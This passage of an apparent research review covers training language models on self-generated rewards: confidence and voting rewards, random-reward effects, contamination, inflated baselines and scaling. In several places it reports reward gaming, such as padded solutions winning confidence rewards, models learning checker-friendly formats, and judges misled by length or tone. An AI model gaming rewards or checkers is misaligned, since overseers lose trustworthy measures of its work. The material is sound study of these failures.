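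The team trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B for one pass through MATH, which took 115 steps. The table gives average accuracy over 12 maths and science benchmarks. "Best" means the version that scored highest on a validation set with known answers.

| Model | Untrained | Intuitor, best | SIF, best | SIF, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.7% | 24.9% | 26.9% | 26.2% |
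| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.0% | 34.5% | 39.1% | 39.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.2% | 43.5% | 46.6% | 45.3% |

SIF's final models kept most of their gains, although two of the three were slightly worse than their best versions. The team also adapted two 1.5-billion-parameter models to test questions for 80 steps, and both ended above their starting accuracy on all seven benchmarks.

In control runs on Qwen3-1.7B, neither using fewer solutions nor using a binary reward was enough to produce SIF's stability. Randomly discarding 10%, 20% or 40% of the solutions didn't prevent Intuitor from collapsing, and its accuracy on MATH ended at 0%, 3% and 15%, respectively. Giving a reward of 1 to the two most confident solutions out of eight raised peak accuracy to 75.9%, but accuracy still fell to 6.1% by the end of training.

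SIF still rewards confidence, however. It rejects a solution whose high average confidence comes from a few very certain stretches, but a wrong solution that is more certain throughout would win. A solution padded with predictable repetition would, in principle, also win, because the padding raises the confidence of most of the ranked groups. Lu and colleagues don't claim that SIF guarantees stability, and say that such a claim would need separate analysis.

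The learning rate also shrinks during the SIF runs, which makes the later steps a weaker test of the method. Intuitor collapsed under the same schedule, so SIF clearly delays collapse in this setting. But 115 steps are too few to tell whether it does more than delay collapse, because ordinary intrinsic rewards with well-chosen settings lasted about 1,000 steps in the runs by He and colleagues.

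## What the reported gains consist of

A model that scores higher on a benchmark after training on a self-generated reward may be reasoning better, or it may just be putting its answers in the format the scoring program expects or recalling test questions that leaked into its earlier training data. The researchers may also have understated the untrained model's ability. Or the model may now solve familiar problems more consistently but no longer find the rare solutions it used to. Several of these explanations can be true at once, and each requires a different test.

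| Explanation | Test |
|---|---|
| Better reasoning | Does the gain appear on new problems and in several model families? |
| Better format | Does a reward for format alone produce the same gain? |
| Understated baseline | How well does the untrained model do with a good prompt and sensible settings? |
| Leaked questions | Can the model complete test questions from their opening words? |
| Less variety | Does the gain survive when both models get many attempts at each problem? |

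### Training on coin tosses

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on rewards that ranged from accurate to meaningless. The random reward gave each solution a 1 or a 0 with equal probability, whatever it contained. Another reward went only to solutions that matched a particular wrong answer, chosen because it had been the model's most common answer. After 300 steps, accuracy on MATH-500 had risen from 49.4% by the following amounts:

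| Reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| True answers | 29.1 |
| Majority vote, fixed before training | 27.1 |
| Wrong answers | 24.1 |
| Random | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Training with the majority-vote reward produced a 27-point gain, only about six points more than training with a random reward. Without that comparison, the gain would have looked like strong evidence that the model had learned a great deal from the vote.

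Other model families responded differently. OLMo-2-7B improved only with true rewards, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct only with the more informative ones. Shao and colleagues also ran TTRL on ten models. It worked consistently on Qwen but often brought no gain elsewhere. But Zuo and colleagues had reported a 15-point gain from TTRL for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They had measured that model's starting accuracy at 48.6%, while Shao and colleagues measured it at 36.8%.

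Part of the gain from training on random rewards comes from Qwen2.5-Math-7B writing code more often. Before this training, the model wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 solutions and predicted the output itself, because it couldn't run the code. These solutions were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. The training raised the share with code to as much as 95.6%. If accuracy within each group had stayed the same, this shift alone would have added about ten points, nearly half the gain.

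A prompt could produce much of the same gain. Making the untrained model begin every solution with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy to 64.4%. The same opening lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%.

Code use explains only part of the gains, however. When Shao and colleagues rewarded only solutions without Python, the format reward stopped helping, but the reward for wrong answers still raised MATH-500 accuracy as much as before. They suggest that many of the wrong answers were close to the right ones, so the reward still favoured mostly sound reasoning. With true rewards, the share of code rose and then fell again as the model got better at solving problems in words, so these rewards seem to have taught it more than to use code.

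### The dispute over clipping

Random rewards shouldn't push a model in any direction on average, because a solution's advantage is as likely to be positive as negative and its expected value is zero. Shao and colleagues attribute the systematic push to GRPO's clipping rule, an explanation their February 2026 revision of the paper made more prominent.

GRPO usually makes several updates from one batch of solutions. Clipping removes the incentive to raise a token's probability once it passes (1 + ε) times its value at the start of the batch. With ε = 0.2, a common setting, the limit for a token with a probability of 0.01 is 0.012. For a token at 0.9, the limit is 1.08, which is above the maximum probability of 1, so clipping never limits its increase. Rewards given by chance can therefore strengthen common tokens further than rare ones, which amplifies habits such as writing code.

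When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards no longer produced the same rise within 650 steps. But their runs without clipping varied widely with the random seed, and some improved or declined by chance.

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues (2025) found further evidence that the algorithm matters. Under random rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy stayed flat with RLOO and REBEL, two algorithms without clipping, while GRPO raised it with one seed and lowered it with another. In a separate test without a language model, they used GRPO to train a policy to choose between two equally good options, and the policy drifted towards whichever option had been more likely at the start.

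Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, accept that clipping makes a model more confident but deny that this explains the gains. They bound clipping's contribution to the update and conclude that clipping provides no meaningful learning signal. They also find that lower entropy does not by itself improve accuracy. In their experiments, random rewards helped some Llama and QwQ models too. QwQ comes from the Qwen team, so the Llama results are better evidence that the effect extends beyond the Qwen family.

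Their alternative explanation is that random rewards do less damage to a stronger model. If seven of a model's eight solutions are correct, random rewards can go to at most one wrong solution, but if only two are correct, they can go to as many as six. This is a better explanation of why strong models withstand random rewards than of why they improve, because most of the solutions penalised at random in a strong model are also correct.

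Both sides agree that clipping concentrates probability on what the model already favours. Whether this helps must depend on what the model favours. Neither the single-seed gains nor the theory shows how much of the 21.4 points comes from this effect.

### Leaked test questions

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave models the first 60% of each test problem and checked whether they reproduced the rest word for word.

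| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025 version) | 0% | 0% |

The Qwen model also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. It had almost certainly been trained on these problems. On LiveMathBench, published after the model's release, it answered only 2% correctly.

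The results from *Spurious Rewards* fit this pattern. On AIME 2024, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by 10.2 points and true rewards raised it by 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the model, true rewards clearly did better than the other rewards, which changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points. Each test has only 30 questions, so this comparison is rough.

Wu and colleagues tested how leaks affect training with RandomCalculation, a program they built to generate long arithmetic expressions that no model can have seen. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily on these expressions when it was rewarded for correct answers. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made the model worse. They conclude that contamination, rather than Qwen's strength in mathematics, explains its reported gains from random rewards.

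That conclusion goes somewhat further than the experiment supports. Long calculations differ from competition problems in more than novelty, and the habits that help with one may not help with the other. Shao and colleagues also found that the model stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in well-known problems, which recalling answers can't explain. But it stopped writing code when they retold the same problems with a different story. Exposure to the benchmarks may have taught it to recognise kinds of problem and their solutions, as well as particular answers.

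In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for memorised answers inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B by comparing the model before and after training on spurious rewards. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns a text higher probability. On MATH-500, the perplexity of the correct answers fell during training while that of the full text rose. The model was therefore getting better at predicting the answers but worse at predicting the questions. In Llama, both perplexities rose.

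They then copied internal activations from the trained model into the untrained one, one layer at a time, to see which layers restored the correct answers. The effect stayed strong up to layers 18–20 and dropped sharply at layer 21. Llama showed no such pattern. The team could raise or lower the model's performance on contaminated questions by strengthening or weakening particular components in these layers. This is more direct evidence for recall than accuracy scores are.

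However, Yan and colleagues count a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, and a question can meet this test without having been leaked. They include Minerva among the contaminated benchmarks, although Qwen could complete almost none of Minerva's problems in the experiment by Wu and colleagues. Accuracy also rose slightly on LiveMathBench, which Yan and colleagues use as an uncontaminated control, and the model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. They attribute this gain to better formatting and latent ability.

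### Random rewards as a probe of dormant ability

Contamination can't explain gains on problems that a program has just generated. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, report such gains for OLMo-2-7B, using versions saved at different points in its original training. They propose using random rewards to measure dormant ability, meaning skills that a model has but doesn't yet use reliably.

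They describe three stages. Early in pretraining, even true rewards barely help. Later, true rewards work but random ones remain weak. Once the model enters mid-training, when developers add more carefully selected and task-focused text, random rewards sometimes produce large gains too. A model's starting accuracy alone doesn't show which stage it is in. Two versions of the model both started at 3.5% on the synthetic problems, but under true rewards one reached 8.5% in its best run and the other reached 55%.

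In another experiment, the team trained two versions of the model, one from the end of pretraining and one from the start of mid-training, on the same solutions with the same random rewards. Each row below summarises 16 runs.

| Source of the solutions | Model in training | Start | Average gain | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier version | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
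| Earlier version | Later version | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier version | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later version | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

The later version gained more from either set of solutions. Both models learned from the same solutions, so this is hard to reconcile with the account by Chen and colleagues, in which the accuracy of the solutions determines how much harm random rewards do.

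Scores can rise even when the training questions are meaningless. The team replaced the text of every training problem with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. One version of the model went from 20.5% to 68.5% in its best run. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%.

The average gains are a better guide than the best scores. The large gap between the average and the best run means that most runs with random rewards gained much less than the best one. Finding the best run takes a test with known answers, so choosing among 16 or 32 runs by their accuracy adds information about correctness that the random reward lacks. The team's formal definition of what a model can reach also uses an average over random seeds.

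These findings rule out contamination as the only explanation for the reported gains, though Qwen's results on MATH-500 remain suspect. They also suggest why self-generated rewards depend so much on the starting model. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) likewise connects surprising results in this field to how well the model already suits the task.

### What remained after better baselines

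*Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, 2025) compared the starting scores reported in seven prominent papers with official figures and standardised evaluations of the same models. In most of the papers the starting scores were much too low, and in several cases the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did when tested properly. Common causes were unsuitable sampling temperatures, tight limits on output length, and programs that failed to find the answer in the model's output.

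For example, *Spurious Rewards* reports a starting score of 49.4% on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while several other evaluations put it at about 64%. Measured from the higher figure, the improvement falls from 21 points to about 7 with random rewards, and from 29 to about 14 with true rewards. The model is unusually sensitive to its prompt. A project page, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reports that an irrelevant prompt alone raised its score by 19.4 points over the default prompt. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's official chat template, the fixed wording that wraps each question, also lowers the untrained model's accuracy considerably. Much of the apparent MATH-500 gain from training only brought the model back to its original accuracy without the template.

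Four of the seven papers concern confidence or agreement rewards. Baobao Algorithm Notes, in *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, summarises the objections to each:

- RENT's starting score on GSM8K was low because the model didn't follow the required answer format. With the usual boxed format, the untrained model did better than the trained one.
- Intuitor's trained model didn't exceed the official score of the untrained model when that model saw a few worked examples in its prompt.
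- The entropy-minimisation paper tested its baseline at too low a temperature.
- The SRT paper's starting scores were well below those found elsewhere.

These objections vary in strength. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that comparing a trained model without examples to an untrained one with examples isn't fully fair, but they argue that training which improves reasoning should at least beat a change of prompt, which requires no training. Retesting only the untrained model is also inconclusive, because better settings might raise the trained model's score by just as much. To settle this, researchers would have to test both models in the same way, but most of the papers' trained models hadn't been released. An early version of the critique suggested that most of the gains might be illusory, but the evidence supports only the claim in a later version, that their size is unclear.

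Some gains look robust to this criticism. RENT beat a reward for format alone by about five points on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. TTRL raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 83.4% on MATH-500, well above even the higher baseline, although it trained on the test questions, which had also leaked. RLSC's result looks weaker because it reached only 72.6% with the same model, and its 21-point gain would shrink to about nine if the starting score were 64%. The formatting effect found in *No Free Lunch* also suggests that confidence rewards in general do improve reasoning, but by much less than reported.

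### One attempt or many

Most of these scores are pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is correct. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. For a problem that the model solves with probability p, it is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

and a benchmark score is the average over all problems. To estimate it, researchers usually draw n solutions, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones, and calculate

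pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k solutions from n. With two correct solutions out of 16, the estimate of pass@4 is 45%.

Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k, as in this invented example with two problems:

| Model | Problem A | Problem B | pass@1 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 5% | 17.5% | 98% |
| After training | 95% | 0% | 47.5% | 50% |

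The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer. But it can no longer solve problem B, which the untrained model would usually solve given 64 attempts and a way to recognise a correct answer.

In 2025, Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University compared models in this way before and after RLVR. They questioned whether it improves reasoning at all, according to Weights & Biases' *New studies uncover interesting findings for reasoning models*. The models trained with RLVR did better with few attempts, but the original models caught up as k grew and could overtake them. On this reading, RLVR mostly makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes, even though its rewards are based on correct answers.

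Other researchers object that a high pass@k can come from guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 independent random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. Some of them therefore check the reasoning as well as the answer, and argue that RLVR does encourage correct reasoning. Another objection is that a model can learn something new and lose variety at the same time, so its pass@k may fall despite the new ability. If training cuts the chance of solving a problem on each attempt from 5% to 0.5%, pass@64 drops from 96% to 27%, but the model can still solve it.

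Extra sampling doesn't easily reproduce some other results, such as those from training that rewards success across several attempts, or from self-play that creates variations on existing problems. Wu and colleagues found that correct rewards took Qwen2.5-Math-7B beyond their estimate of the untrained model's ceiling on RandomCalculation. On MATH-500, they based that ceiling on 16 attempts, which is rather few, because a model that solves a problem 1% of the time has only a 15% chance of solving it in 16 attempts.

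RLVR can therefore narrow or widen the set of problems a model solves, depending on the task and the training. Intrinsic rewards can do less to widen it, because sharpening tends to suppress correct answers that the model gives less often than a wrong one.

### Controls for a convincing result

The most informative control is a second training run with the same model, data and algorithm but random rewards. A third run should reward format alone. If training with a confidence reward clearly outperforms both, the reward's information about the answers probably explains some of the gain. These runs should include models from at least two families, because models vary widely in how well they tolerate bad rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that one Qwen model reached 72% on MATH-500 with the rewards for 40% of the questions flipped, compared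 with 76% without errors, while a Llama model collapsed when 30% were flipped.

Researchers should also test the untrained model fairly, by trying several ordinary prompts, including one with worked examples, and then using the same settings before and after training. Scores also depend on the program that checks the answers. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of common answer checkers accepted between 54% and 95% of the same correct answers written in different ways. Under the strictest configuration, a model could gain many points by learning to write fractions in the form the checker accepts, without solving any new problems.

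Test problems should be newer than the model or freshly generated to rule out leaks, and they should resemble the tasks the method is claimed to help with. Even a benchmark without leaks can be uninformative. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking RL Evaluation* that training on a benchmark's training set gave nearly the same score as training on its test set. Such a benchmark is a poor test of whether a method generalises to problems unlike those used in training.

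Small tests and single runs also make reported gains less reliable. A score of 30% on AIME's 30 questions has a standard error of about eight percentage points, and changing the random seed can shift results by ten points or more. Researchers should fix the stopping point in advance and report the average over several seeds, not the best run. They should also report pass@k for a range of k and read a sample of the correct solutions to check that the reasoning supports the answer. If they release the trained models and individual outputs, others can repeat the comparison with a different prompt or checker.

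## How far the methods extend in size, subject and use

Training on self-generated rewards might help only small models, stop helping after a short run, work only in subjects such as mathematics, or never be adopted for the models that most people use. The table shows how far the main published experiments went in model size, training length and subject.

| Method | Largest model trained | Longest run | Subject of the training tasks |
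|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence rewards | 14 billion parameters | About 270 updates (1.7 billion) | Mathematics, programming |
| Majority voting | 32 billion | Over 1,500 updates (7 billion) | Mathematics, science questions |
| Absolute Zero and close variants | 14 billion | At least 450 updates (4 billion) | Short Python programs |
| R-Zero | 8 billion | Four rounds, or 60 solver updates (4 billion) | Mathematics |

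Two systems cover a wider range of subjects by drawing on outside material. SPICE uses web documents to train models of up to 8 billion parameters, and Self-play SWE-RL uses software repositories to train a 32-billion-parameter model. The longest runs in the table all used models with 7 billion parameters or fewer, so they can't show whether a larger model would have lasted longer.

### Larger models and longer runs

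Gains don't grow consistently with model size. Absolute Zero brought larger gains to larger Qwen2.5-Coder models, but R-Zero and SPICE both brought smaller gains to Qwen3-8B-Base than to Qwen3-4B-Base. Starting scores may explain part of the difference. Larger models often start with higher scores and so have less room to improve, but Absolute Zero's 7B and 14B models started with about the same score.

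The number of updates is a rough measure of a training run's length, because batches differ in size. Self-rewarded training ran for 1,500 updates, each with 16 problems and 32 solutions per problem, for a total of 768,000 solutions. The 1,000-step run by He and colleagues used about 512,000 solutions, and both runs ended in collapse.

Self-training in rounds can stall even sooner. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested EasyRL, a semi-supervised method that reuses pseudo-labelled data in each round, on two models. By the third round, the average maths score had risen from 37.1 to 40.3 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and from 45.3 to 50.6 for the 7B version. Further rounds added little or lowered the score. The larger model gained more but stalled at about the same point. Yu and colleagues attribute the stalling to errors building up in the pseudo-labels.

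Another test measured how varied a model's self-written tasks are. Several leading models each wrote 1,000 requests without seeing any examples, and each set received a Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct kinds of request it contains. DeepSeek-V4 scored 12.0 and GPT-5.5 scored 11.1, ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 and an updated Kimi K2. A pool of 175 existing instructions scored 20.0, and requests generated from prompts that drew on the whole pool scored 29.1. Even strong models therefore wrote more varied requests when given outside examples, although a wider range of topics doesn't necessarily mean a wider range of skills.

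### Confidence rewards for programming

Majority voting is hard to apply to programming because two programs can do the same job with different code, and comparing them usually requires running them. Confidence rewards avoid this problem. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, June 2026) tested whether such rewards help models write programs. Two of its authors had also worked on Intuitor.

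The experiments used 6,753 competitive programming problems and four confidence rewards, each averaged over the tokens of a solution: self-certainty, negative token entropy, the log-probability of the output, and the gap between the two most likely tokens. The baseline was GRPO with rewards from test cases. Each update used 64 problems with 16 solutions per problem, and the main experiments started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B.

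On LiveCodeBench v5, GRPO with test cases reached 15.4% at update 100. The entropy reward reached 16.6% at update 30 and the log-probability reward reached 15.1% at update 50, but neither improved further. The score with self-certainty fell to 9.3% by update 200.

By update 100, solutions from the models trained on confidence had shrunk from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049, while GRPO's were still about 5,300. As in some runs in *No Free Lunch*, solutions shrank even though the rewards were averages. The paper's appendix instead reports that, under the same settings, solutions grew to roughly the 8,192-token limit for three of the four rewards. The two accounts may come from different stages of training or from separate runs.

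The team then tried other models, and for two of them also ran a control with random rewards. The scores are for single attempts on LiveCodeBench v5:

| Model | Test cases | Best confidence reward | Random reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 18.5% | 14.5% (gap between top two tokens) | 15.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.6% | 41.5% (self-certainty) | Not run |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 22.1% | 17.1% (gap between top two tokens) | 15.5% |

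The 1.5B model did better here than in the main experiment partly because the team let it write solutions of up to 16,000 tokens. The 7B model's random-reward score also comes from a test with this longer limit, in which GRPO scored 21.4%.

Qwen3-4B is the exception. Self-certainty beat GRPO by seven points, and the entropy reward beat GRPO by almost three. Self-certainty still led when the run ended at update 105. Jin and colleagues suggest that confidence rewards work once a model has enough capacity. Size alone can't be the reason, because the 7B model didn't benefit in the same way. Qwen3-4B was much better at programming than the 7B model, so its starting ability may matter more than its number of parameters.

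There are several reasons to be cautious about this result. The team didn't train Qwen3-4B with random rewards, which did about as well as confidence rewards on the other two models. On LiveCodeBench v6, which has newer problems, self-certainty and GRPO scored about the same, at 26.3% and 26.5%. The v5 test has 279 problems, so each score has a standard error of up to three points. The seven-point lead on v5 is unlikely to be sampling noise alone, but it comes from one training run on one test.

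Training on confidence also made confidence less informative about whether a program was correct. After 105 updates of self-certainty training, the 1.5B model's confidence had risen for both correct and incorrect programs, and it separated the two less well than the GRPO-trained model's confidence did. Zhao and colleagues had found the opposite in mathematics, where confidence separated correct from incorrect answers most clearly in the model trained with Intuitor.

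A confidence reward might still be useful as a first stage, before a team has written test cases. Jin and colleagues took models from different points in the self-certainty run and trained each for 40 more updates with test cases. The model from update 50 reached 15.1%, close to the 15.4% from training with test cases from the start, but the models from updates 80 and 105 reached only 12.5% and 12.0%. Switching late did less harm with the entropy reward, where the model from update 105 recovered to 14.8%. The first stage might reduce the number of test cases needed, but it didn't raise the final score.

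Some settings had opposite effects on training with the two kinds of reward. Reusing each batch three times, with looser clipping, raised GRPO's final score to 17.7%. With the entropy reward, reusing each batch three times lowered the final score from 13.9% to 8.3%. More training on the same solutions helps when the reward is accurate but speeds up collapse when the reward is the model's confidence.

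All these tasks involve self-contained programs. The study didn't test agents that work on whole repositories, where test suites are often incomplete, though much of the case for confidence rewards in programming concerns such agents.

### Science, tool use and open-ended writing

Agreement rewards such as those in TTRL and EMPO have mostly brought gains on science questions. But the tests were multiple-choice, so they don't show whether rewarding agreement helps a model design an experiment or interpret an unexpected result.

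Researchers have extended self-play to images and tool use in systems such as Agent0 and the visual agent trained with a margin reward. Tool use complicates self-generated training because a model takes many steps, sees only part of its surroundings, and may not learn until much later whether an early choice was good. Yang and colleagues point out that practice environments must also reproduce the real consequences of actions. If every refund succeeds in a simulated online shop, for example, a model that trains there won't learn what to do when one fails.

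Open-ended writing has received much less attention. Yu and colleagues surveyed self-play studies by subject and found that most were in subjects with automatic checks. They also tested nine models as judges of open-ended responses, using 150 cases designed to mislead a judge through length, formatting or tone, with 50 of each kind. The judges' average accuracy was between 36% and 54%, while choosing randomly between two responses would give 50%. A judge below 50% tends to prefer the worse response, so training on its verdicts would reward the features that mislead it.

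Giving the judges written criteria, or rubrics, raised their average accuracy to between 64% and 84%. DeepSeek-V3.2 improved from 36% to 75% and GPT-5.1 from 54% to 75%. The cases were chosen to be difficult, so accuracy on ordinary writing may be higher. But the improvement suggests that a judge of open-ended work needs clear criteria, and if people write those criteria, they still supply part of the reward.

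### Rewards from unlabelled text

Language models can also train without labels on ordinary text, because the next word in the text is the answer to each prediction. They already learn this way in pretraining. Several groups have turned next-word prediction into a reinforcement learning task, in which a model reasons before it predicts.

Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, give a model the beginning of a text and have it write out its reasoning before predicting what comes next. The reward is 1 if the prediction exactly matches the text that follows and ends at a token boundary, and 0 otherwise. In one example, the model is given "Electric force grows with charge" and must predict the next word, "size". The model makes eight attempts at each position, and GRPO reinforces those that predict correctly.

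The team calls this reward "intrinsic" because it needs no annotation, but it comes from the text rather than from the model itself. The writer determined the correct word, though not to train a model, and the model gets no reward for eight confident attempts at the wrong one.

"Reinforcement Pre-Training" trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B for 1,000 updates. On the hardest positions in held-out text, the trained model predicted 23.8% of tokens correctly, compared with 20.4% when the original model predicted them directly. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro rose from 68.9% to 71.1%. On 200 questions with checkable answers, the trained model scored 56.3%, compared with 51.2% for the original, and it still scored higher after both models had trained on correct answers.

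Dong and colleagues trained on 4,428 competition maths problems and their solutions, although they present the method as a way to use web text. Their evidence for scaling is also limited to a smooth curve fitted to prediction accuracy at six points between updates 100 and 1,200, along which accuracy rose steadily. All six points come from training a single model, so they don't show how the method behaves with larger models or far more text.

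RLP (reinforcement learning pre-training), which Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, developed at Nvidia and elsewhere, uses a graded reward. It measures how much a piece of reasoning c helps the model to predict the actual next token x:

reward = log p(x | text so far, c) − log p̄(x | text so far)

p is the probability the model gives the actual token after reasoning, and p̄ is the probability given by a slowly updated copy that doesn't reason. If reasoning raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.4, the reward is +0.69. If reasoning instead makes the model almost certain of a different token and leaves only 0.001 for the actual one, the reward is −5.3, whereas a reward for confidence would be higher in this case than in the first.

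The average of this reward over possible next tokens equals the reduction in cross-entropy, the usual measure of prediction error. Hatamizadeh and colleagues update the copy slowly because a frozen copy would fall too far behind the improving model, and one that kept pace exactly would bring the difference close to zero.

Training Qwen3-1.7B-Base with RLP on a billion tokens of academic papers, maths textbooks and web pages raised its average over maths and science benchmarks from 30.3 to 36.0. Ordinary next-token training on the same text raised it only to 30.9. After both models had the same further training on worked examples and correct answers, the gap was smaller, with the RLP model averaging 42.5 and the other 39.9. In a separate comparison with equal compute, ordinary training used 35 times as much text and still did worse.

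The gains for a larger model, Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2, look bigger but are harder to interpret. Its average rose from 42.8% to 61.3%, mostly because of gains on multiple-choice tests of academic subjects. It rose from 54.1% to 78.8% on MMLU, from 24.2% to 53.1% on MMLU-Pro and from 25.3% to 39.9% on GPQA, but fell from 70.6% to 57.2% on AMC 2023. The further training alone raised the original model's MMLU score to 73.6%, compared with 78.2% for the RLP version, so much of the initial difference may have come from learning how to answer such tests. In mathematics, RLP kept a lead of about five points after the same training.

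*Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) rewards the prediction of longer segments instead of single tokens. The model either continues a passage or fills a gap between two passages, and the reward depends on how its version compares with the original. Because a segment can express the same idea in different words, this comparison requires more judgment than matching one token.

These methods can get more signal from more data because each new document supplies new answers. A majority vote produces no update once all the samples agree, but a model that agrees with itself can still be wrong about the next word in a text. The reward is noisy, since good reasoning may lead to a reasonable word that the author didn't choose, and text can repeat false claims.

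Computation is a more immediate limit. The main run of Dong and colleagues made eight attempts at each of 256 positions per update, for a total of about two million attempts at roughly 256,000 positions. Hatamizadeh and colleagues chose only one token per document. Both experiments show that the reward can improve a model, but neither comes close to using every token in a large collection of text.

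### Learning from generated programs alone

*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) goes further and uses no human text even in pretraining. It trains two models from random starting weights. The generator writes short programs in a minimal programming language, and the learner predicts their output one byte at a time. Every program runs and produces some output, so the learner always has a true answer to predict. As in Absolute Zero, running the programs provides a check from outside the models.

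The team first considered rewarding the generator for output that was hard to predict, but a program can achieve this by adding random bytes, from which the learner gains nothing. They chose a reward based on the learner's progress instead:

reward = |⟨g, P · (θ_half − θ_now)⟩|

Here g is the change in the learner's weights that would most increase its error on the program's output, θ_now is its current weights, and θ_half is its weights halfway through training so far. P scales each weight's contribution according to the learner's optimiser, and the angle brackets measure how closely the two directions match. A program gets a high reward if learning from it would continue the learner's recent progress. Output that the learner already predicts well gets little reward, and random bytes should too. But because the formula takes the absolute value, a program that would strongly reverse this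 progress can get as much reward as one that would continue it.

Cowsik and colleagues then tested the learner on real text, code, images, speech, music and DNA, none of which it had trained on. Its prediction error fell as they spent more compute, following the curve

error = E + A · C^(−α)

where C is compute and E is the level that the error approaches. Programs from a fixed random source improved the learner much more slowly, which suggests that the adaptive choice of programs matters. For most kinds of data, the exponent α was similar to values from training directly on natural data. This means that the error above E shrinks at a similar rate, but two models can share that rate and still approach very different levels of error.

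Real data had a small influence. The team used prediction error on web text and DNA to choose training settings, but never to update the weights. They also chose the reward formula after trying several at small scale.

The study supports the claim that a model can learn general patterns, such as copying and repetition, without seeing any human data. It doesn't show that such a model can answer questions, and the researchers say in Science X's *AI learns to predict the world without ever seeing it* that the method can't teach facts about the world without exposure to reality. In the same article, Yoav Levine, who supervised the work, calls it a proof of concept on small models. Science X also reports that pretraining this way helped a model learn faster from real data, which may be the method's more practical use.

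### What developers disclose about their rewards

The clearest evidence that major models are trained with these methods comes from their developers' own descriptions. Moonshot AI and DeepSeek report that Kimi K2 and DeepSeekMath-V2, respectively, learned partly from the verdicts of judges shaped by human judgments. These reports show that developers use self-judging, but not that they rely on confidence or majority votes without human standards.

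Research on a company's model is weaker evidence that the company uses a method in practice. Anthropic tested Internal Coherence Maximization on a variant of Claude 4 Sonnet, and Nvidia tested RLP on one of its Nemotron models, but neither experiment shows that the company used the method to train the versions it released. Anthropic's comparison used production-grade human labels, so the company had such labels available, but this doesn't show how much each released model depended on them.

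A developer could also state that it did not use self-generated rewards, and that would be evidence that it didn't. A technical report that doesn't mention them leaves the question open, because companies can omit parts of their training for commercial reasons. Chen and colleagues note that outsiders can see what leading laboratories do only through what the laboratories publish, and that they therefore see least of the most advanced work.

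Published research gives some indication of which methods people trust. In nearly all the papers that Chen and colleagues surveyed, a model improves against a fixed outside standard, typically with an automatic signal and people auditing the results. They also found that new systems for revising a model's answers almost always add outside evidence, such as retrieved documents or the results of running a program, and that papers on unaided self-correction have become rare.

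## What self-generated rewards mean for human oversight

Developers who train a model on an outside reward can examine that reward separately from the model. This is harder with a self-generated reward, because the model supplies the score, the tasks or both. To oversee a training objective, people must be able to see what earns reward, predict which behaviour the reward will strengthen, and correct the reward when it strengthens the wrong behaviour.

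Yang and colleagues use a five-level ladder to describe how much work people still do during training. At the first level, people judge each output. At the second, reusable evaluators built on human judgments replace them. The third level uses rewards that need no human evaluation, and at the fourth, people no longer design the tasks and environments. The fifth is an idealised loop in which the model, its rewards, its tasks and its environments all change together. They say the ladder doesn't measure reliability or alignment. It also doesn't show whether people could step back in if something went wrong.

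### What people can read, predict and correct

| Source of the reward | Read | Predict | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test suite | Each test states what it requires | Mostly, apart from loopholes | Add or repair a test |
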